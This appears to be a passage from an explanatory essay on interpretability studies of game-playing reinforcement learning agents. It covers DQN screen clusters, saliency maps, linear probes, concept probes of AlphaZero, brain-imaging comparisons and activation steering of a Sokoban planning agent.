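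Other methods learn to find objects without labels. Slot Attention gives a network a fixed number of "slots" that compete to describe parts of a picture, and trains it to rebuild the picture from them. Researchers have applied such methods to Atari, and at least one system from 2024 learned both its objects and its moves without supervision. But according to the 2025 OCCAM study, designers often still have to specify the maximum number of objects and which properties matter, and they have to train the object finder before the agent can start learning to play. Training a network to rebuild the picture also puts little pressure on it to represent the ball in Pong, which is only a few pixels.

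Better methods may well overcome these problems and give agents the same protection against new colours that hand-made objects do. But they probably wouldn't stop an agent from following its opponent's paddle, since even a perfect list of objects didn't.

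## What has been found inside the networks

A DQN that misses the ball in Pong when its opponent stands still may represent the ball but give it too little weight, or it may not represent the ball at all. To find out which, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, and preferably change it and see how the play changes. They have tried several methods, some of which give much stronger evidence than others, but the most convincing experiment was on an agent that isn't a DQN.

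### Clusters of similar screens

In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor mapped Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man as DeepMind had mapped Space Invaders, but studied the maps in much more detail. They placed 120,000 screens on a map, coloured it by features such as the ball's position or the number of missing bricks, and looked for what the screens in each cluster had in common. They also traced how the agent moved between clusters.

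In Breakout, three clusters contain screens from when the agent is digging its tunnel on the left. In one, the ball is heading for the tunnel, in another it is on the right, and in the third it is bouncing back from the bricks. Once play enters these clusters, it stays there until the tunnel is open. The estimated value rises as the bricks in the tunnel disappear and peaks when the last one goes. Play then moves to clusters where the ball is above or below the wall.

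Zahavy and colleagues describe the digging as an *option*, which in reinforcement learning means a stretch of behaviour with its own starting and stopping conditions. Designers usually had to write options by hand, but this DQN seems to have learned one by itself. The simplest account of the tunnel, that deep notches tend to come before a lot of points, also predicts the rising value. The network's internal activity distinguishes digging from the rest of the game, which is somewhat more than that account requires. But screens from the same phase of the game look alike, so the clusters may partly reflect that similarity.

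A better clue comes from a bug in the emulator that sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is completely open. The screens where this happens form their own cluster, and the network values them as highly as the other tunnel screens. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the network's representation depends on how the game behaves and not only on the pixels. The result is also what one would expect if the network's concepts follow reward, because a wall that lets the ball through is worth as many points as a wall with a hole in it. A person, however, would think of the tunnel as still blocked and the ball's passage as a glitch.

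The results from Seaquest are less impressive. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. A player who surfaces without a diver loses a life. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Its map separates screens by the amount of oxygen and by whether the submarine is carrying a diver, and the agent had learned not to surface completely without one. Yet the estimated value didn't rise when a diver was on board or available to collect, and the agent never collected more than two. Zahavy and colleagues write that the agent "did not understand the concept of collecting a diver" and sometimes treated divers as enemies.

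The rewards explain much of this. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, but divers earn points only after the player has collected six of them and surfaced, and reward clipping removes most of that bonus. So the network distinguishes having a diver from not having one, which matters for getting air, but its value estimates don't reflect the points divers could eventually bring. It has a concept of a diver, though a narrower one than ours.

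In Pac-Man, the agent collected the four bonus bricks at specific times and in a fixed order, which suggests it had learned a route more than a general way to play. It also gave low values to screens with a bonus box worth 100 points. Reward clipping probably explains this too, since the box counted for no more than an ordinary brick in training.

All these interpretations depend on people deciding what the screens in each cluster have in common. An untrained network might also group similar-looking screens. The maps are therefore a good way to get ideas about what a DQN has learned, but they don't show which differences between clusters affect its moves.

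### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small patch of the current frame and measuring how much the agent's preferences changed. Let π(I) be the scores that the network gives to the possible moves after a sequence of frames I. Let I′ be the same sequence with a patch around position (i, j) blurred in the latest frame. The saliency of that position is

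S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

or half the sum of the squared changes in the scores. Suppose the network scores "left" at 2.0 and "right" at 1.0, and blurring the ball changes these to 1.5 and 1.8. The saliency of the ball is then ½ × (0.5² + 0.8²), or about 0.45. If blurring a corner of the wall changes each score by only 0.1, the saliency there is 0.01. Repeating this across the screen produces a heat map.

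The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied learned with A3C, not Q-learning, and had a memory that carried information from one frame to the next. In Space Invaders, saliency maps highlighted a particular alien before the agent shot it, which suggested that the agent was aiming rather than firing indiscriminately. In Breakout, the part of the network that estimates future reward suddenly became sensitive to the far left of the wall and remained so for about 70 frames. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents played badly, several partly trained ones seemed to ignore the ghosts. The researchers then noticed that the game gave no penalty for getting caught.

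The researchers also tested their saliency maps on agents they had set up to rely on hints. They added a few pixels to the top of the screen that showed which move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. For a control group, the extra pixels were random. Both groups played at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed that only the first group depended heavily on the hints. When 31 students had to pick the agent with the more robust strategy, 35.5% chose the control agent after watching ordinary videos, and 58.1% chose it after watching videos with saliency maps.

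A saliency map can reveal a crude shortcut when the cue is in a separate corner of the screen. The Pong results are harder to interpret. The agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the computer's paddle couldn't return. While the ball was approaching, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the agent's preferences, but blurring the ball hardly did. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves.

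That may be right, but the method blurs only the latest frame, and this agent has a memory. It could still have a good internal record of the ball's path when saliency on the ball is low, just as a person who saw the ball a moment ago can work out where it is now without looking again.

High saliency can also mislead. If a Pong policy aims for the average of the ball's height and the opponent's, its target changes when the ball moves, so a saliency map would highlight the ball. Someone who saw the map could reasonably think that the agent had learned to follow the ball, and would be surprised when it missed once the opponent stood still.

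### Testing the explanations

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about the behaviour of deep RL agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of the claims came with any further experiment. They then tested three such explanations by altering rebuilt copies of Breakout and Amidar. Their agents used the convolutional design of the 2015 DQN but learned with A2C.

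Saliency maps for the Breakout agent lit up around the gap in the wall, and one explanation was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the gap when the gap moved. To test this, Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern and slid it sideways, and in some tests they also moved the ball and paddle. The bright area became weaker when the gap moved left and stronger when it moved right, so the agent's sensitivity depended on where the gap was, not just on whether there was one.

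This result bears on Marcus's claim that the Breakout agent has no concept of a tunnel. To a person, a gap on the right is as much a tunnel as a gap on the left. An agent that always digs in the same place doesn't need to learn this, just as it doesn't need to learn about paddles at other heights. The agent may still represent a tunnel in its usual place, and the rearranged wall was also unfamiliar to it. But the result is good evidence that this agent, at least, lacks a concept of a tunnel that stays the same across the screen.

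In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent may have been using the score to track its progress along a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the displayed number to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, keeping it fixed, or making it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, typically because it died early, although the game's rules and objects stayed the same. But the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, and it was statistically significant in only one case.

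The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it. A person choosing where to go next in Amidar doesn't need the score, but an agent that has nearly memorised a route past enemies that move on a fixed schedule could use it as a clock, because the score only goes up.

Zahavy and colleagues suspected that DQN had a similar problem in Breakout. Clearing both walls is worth 896 points, but the best networks of the time scored only about 450, roughly the value of one wall. The screen looks the same for both walls except for the displayed score. The team's saliency maps also showed that the score affected DQN's value estimates. They suggested training a network with the score hidden, which would be a better test than the maps.

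The third explanation was that the Amidar agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were close. Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency in 1,000 frames of play. Moving the enemies nearer or further away also barely changed their saliency, so the pattern that had suggested the explanation apparently did not exist.

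They also criticise explanations that no experiment could refute, citing as an example Zahavy and colleagues' remark that the Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy. The remark is vague, but an experimenter could make it testable by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same position and comparing the network's values for firing and for steering towards it. If the values hardly changed, the network would be treating the two alike, at least when choosing those moves.

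### Reading facts from the activity

A *linear probe* asks a more precise question than a heat map: can a very simple classifier work out some fact about the game from the activity inside the network? The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many screens, and records the activity *g* of one layer. The probe then learns a list of weights *w* for each possible answer *k*, such as "ball on the left" or "ball on the right", and calculates

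score of answer k = wₖ · g

A probe scores each answer only by adding up the layer's activities with fixed weights, then guesses the answer with the highest score. It can't do much processing of its own, so if it guesses correctly on new screens, the layer must contain the information in a fairly accessible form.

A probe can find the ball's position in a layer even if the network did nothing to extract it and doesn't use it. The position is already in the pixels, so a layer may simply pass it on, and later layers can ignore it. A probe would easily find the ball's position in the Pong policy that averages two heights.

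The simplest way to check whether a probe's success means anything is to train the same kind of probe on the raw pixels or on an untrained network. Another is a *control task*, in which the probe has to learn made-up labels. For example, one might assign each position of the ball a random letter, so that position 40 is C, position 41 is A and position 42 is C. These letters have nothing to do with the game, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. If it gets 85% of the real labels right and 80% of the made-up ones, its success reflects its ability to memorise more than anything in the network. If it gets 85% of the real labels right but only 35% of the made-up ones, the layer probably does organise the ball's position in a useful way. But neither check shows whether the position affects the agent's moves.

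Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, made it possible to probe for many facts at once. They used commented copies of the code for 22 games to find where the console's memory stores 308 variables, such as the position of the ball. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how often a probe's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

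| What the probe had to read | Always guess the commonest value | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Network trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock and lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Other facts | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

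ST-DIM, the paper's own method, trains a network to match patches of one frame with the frame that follows it. None of the networks in the table learned from game points, so these results don't show what a DQN represents. They do show that probing one would require care, because a probe could read a fair amount even from the untrained network, which had a version of DQN's convolutional design with random weights. That network's average for Breakout was 0.51. A similar result from a trained DQN would be no evidence that it had learned anything about the ball.

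A trained network's high score for a small object such as the ball would be much more informative, because an untrained network does hardly better on small objects than constant guessing. A network can easily fail to represent the ball because it takes up so few pixels, but DQN's training encourages representing it, since the ball affects future points.

Anand and colleagues also found a shortcut in networks that had never received a reward. One method they tested, CPC, trains a network to recognise which frames belong together in time. Boxing shows a clock on the screen, and a network can do this almost perfectly by reading it. The probe scored 0.79 at reading the clock from this network, but between 0.04 and 0.19 for the boxers' positions. Training a network on a goal other than winning points therefore doesn't guarantee that it will represent what a person would consider important.

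### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The most extensive use of probes on a game-playing system is in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues), which tested AlphaZero for a wide range of human concepts, from whether there is a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to how safe a king is. Conventional chess programs already contain formulas for many of these, so the researchers could label positions automatically. They applied a probe for each concept at every stage of the network and at many points during its training.

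Researchers could read many of the concepts more accurately from the network's internal activity than from the board it received as input. This answers the objection that a probe might only be detecting information the network had passed along unchanged. The network must have partly calculated these concepts, or something closely related to them, although it had never seen a human game.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the evaluation depended mostly on material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later, somewhat as they do for people learning chess. Many concepts emerged at about the same early stage, when the program's choice of moves was changing rapidly, and a second training run produced very similar results.

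McGrath and colleagues note that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The match with human concepts was also incomplete, since the probes' errors tended to occur in similar positions. Schut and colleagues later found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. Testing only for human concepts can't show what else a network has learned, and a network's own concept can closely approximate "king safety" yet differ from it in the unusual positions where the difference would matter.

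A more philosophical problem with all such methods is that the researcher specifies a concept by giving the probe examples, and the same examples usually fit several concepts. Suppose the researcher labels thousands of screens from ordinary Pong "ball high" or "ball low" and the probe learns to predict the labels. Since the opponent's paddle follows the ball, the probe may have found the network's representation of either the ball or the paddle, and more screens of the same kind won't show which.

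The remedy in this case is to include screens where the two heights differ. A researcher can do that only after thinking of the alternative explanation, and a complicated game may have many alternatives that nobody has thought of. So the name a researcher gives to an internal feature is always partly a hypothesis about how the feature would behave on screens outside the test.

### Comparing DQN with people's brains

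Another approach compares a DQN directly with people, without using a list of concepts. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues scanned the brains of six people while they played Pong, Space Invaders and Enduro, a driving game. Each person played for four and a half hours in total. The researchers trained a DQN for each game without any human data, then fed each network the screens from the people's games and recorded the activity of its hidden layers.

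They first checked whether these layers contained what people respond to. The DQN usually gave a higher value to moving left when the person moved left, and likewise for moving right. A simple classifier, trained on the hidden layers and the people's moves, then predicted whether a person would go left or right in new stretches of play. It was correct 84.3% of the time in Enduro, 75.0% in Pong and 67.9% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing. These results exclude moments when people went neither left nor right, which people did much more often than the DQN.

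In the main analysis, the researchers used activity in DQN's hidden layers to predict brain activity. For each small volume of the brain, they fitted a weighted sum of DQN's activities and tested it on scans they hadn't used for the fitting. The predictions were significantly better than chance across a network that runs from the visual areas at the back of the brain, through the parietal cortex, to areas that control movement.

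Any network that responds to the ball might predict the activity of a brain that is looking at the ball, so the comparison needs controls. Cross and colleagues also predicted brain activity from the people's hand movements, from a summary of the pixels, from a network trained to compress and rebuild the screens, and from a DQN trained on a different game. The DQN trained on the right game did best in every participant but one. It did better than the network that only rebuilds screens, which suggests that learning from rewards brought its representation somewhat closer to the brain's. But both that network and the DQN trained on the wrong game also did better than the summary of the pixels, so part of the resemblance does not come from learning that particular game.

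Pong was simple enough for the researchers to investigate what the brain and the network had in common. They recorded the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball, then calculated how much each pair of moments differed on these measurements. They did the same with the activity in each layer. A high correlation between the two sets of differences means that moments with similar paddle and ball measurements also produce similar activity in the layer. The correlation was only 0.06 for the raw pixels but 0.53 and 0.55 for DQN's last two hidden layers. Brain activity also showed significant agreement with the paddle and ball measurements in all six people.

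This is probably the best evidence that a DQN organises its last layers around something like the objects in Pong, because the comparison uses the whole pattern of activity rather than testing only whether the ball can be found somewhere in it. The measurements included both the ball and the opponent's paddle, so the overall correlation can't show which of the two the DQN depended on. In a separate analysis, the convolutional filters that best predicted brain activity also carried more information about the ball and the paddles.

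The evidence on stability from Enduro was mixed. The game passes through sunshine, snow, fog and night, which change the colours of the whole screen but don't affect how to steer. Parts of the parietal cortex corresponded best to the DQN filters that carried little information about the weather. However, most of DQN's filters did carry such information, and Cross and colleagues note that DQN plays worse when the contrast changes in a way it didn't encounter in training. The brain seems to discard irrelevant detail more thoroughly than the network.

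In Enduro, flags appear on the scoreboard once the player has passed enough cars, and the game gives no more points until the day is over. During the study, DQN's value estimates fell to zero when the flags appeared, even though the player still had to steer and avoid other cars. The estimates were accurate, because no points were coming, but the researchers had to paste an ordinary scoreboard over every frame to get useful values. A person who sees the flags still thinks of a car ahead as something to avoid, while in a DQN the importance of everything on the road can depend on whether points are available.

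The resemblance between DQN's activity and brain activity doesn't establish that DQN has human concepts. The people and the network were responding to the same screens and needed roughly the same information to play, so their activity could match even if they processed that information in completely different ways. The comparison also used ordinary games, where a shortcut and a humanlike concept can produce much the same activity. Repeating the Pong analysis with an opponent that stands still would be informative, because people and DQN are known to behave differently in that situation.

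### Changing an agent's plan

One way to test whether an agent uses a representation is to change it and see whether the agent's behavior changes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is model-free, like a DQN, but it learns with an actor-critic method, as PPO does. It also has a memory and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

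The board is an 8 × 8 grid. The researchers guessed that an agent that plans ahead might represent two facts about every square, namely the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each fact can be one of the four directions or "never". Both facts concern the future, so determining them from the current board requires working out how the agent will play.

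Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's activations for single squares. Each layer has 32 activations per square, so a probe with five possible answers needs only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, even though the same weights had to work for every square. So the agent represents "a box will leave this square to the left" in much the same way wherever the square is.

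When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the rounds of computation, some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In some examples, the agent first had a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes became more accurate during the wait at predicting what it would later do, as would be expected if the agent was improving a plan.

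All this could still be a record of decisions that some other part of the network was making. To test that, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed its activity *g* at chosen squares by adding the weights from the probe:

new g = g + wₖ

The researchers added the weights for "never" at squares on the short route, and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route at the start of that route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random lists of weights of about the same size. They made 200 puzzles about the player's route and 200 about a box's route by rotating and mirroring 25 designs of each type.

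| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random changes varied widely, so the averages in those columns are rough, but the difference is large. A successful agent still solved the puzzle, and did so by the route the researchers had chosen for it. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map or a probe alone can give, because it shows that the representation affects behaviour in the way one would expect from its supposed meaning.

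The experiment also reduces doubt about how to label a feature. If the weights for "a box will leave this square to the left" represented something that only happens to accompany such pushes, we would have little reason to expect that adding them at another square would send the box left. Other descriptions remain possible, but they have to predict the same effects.

Reinforcement learning without a built-in model of the game can therefore produce representations that look and function like parts of a plan. These representations do more than sort inputs. Some of them also survived quite unusual changes to the game, since the probes still detected sensible routes on boards with extra boxes and targets and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared during play.

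This does not establish that a DQN playing Breakout has something similar. The Sokoban agent receives a board on which every box, wall and target is already marked, so it never has to find objects among pixels. Its layers keep the layout of the board, which makes it natural to represent facts square by square. It also trained on many different puzzles, which, according to the diversity hypothesis, should produce more interpretable features than training on a single fixed game. Bush and colleagues report similar signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

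Neither Zahavy and colleagues nor Cross and colleagues changed the activity inside their DQNs, so their results can't show which internal features move the paddle. Pong would be a good game for testing this. One could train separate probes for the height of the ball and the height of the opponent, using screens on which the two are unrelated. While the ball is high, one could then add the probe's weights for "ball low" to the activity of a hidden layer and see whether the paddle goes down. Doing the same with the opponent's height would show which of the two influences the paddle more.

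If the paddle followed the altered ball height, and still did so with a new background and a recoloured ball, the DQN would have the kind of internal representation it should lack if Marcus is right. If the probe could read the ball's height but altering that height had no effect on the paddle, the network would contain the information without using it to play.
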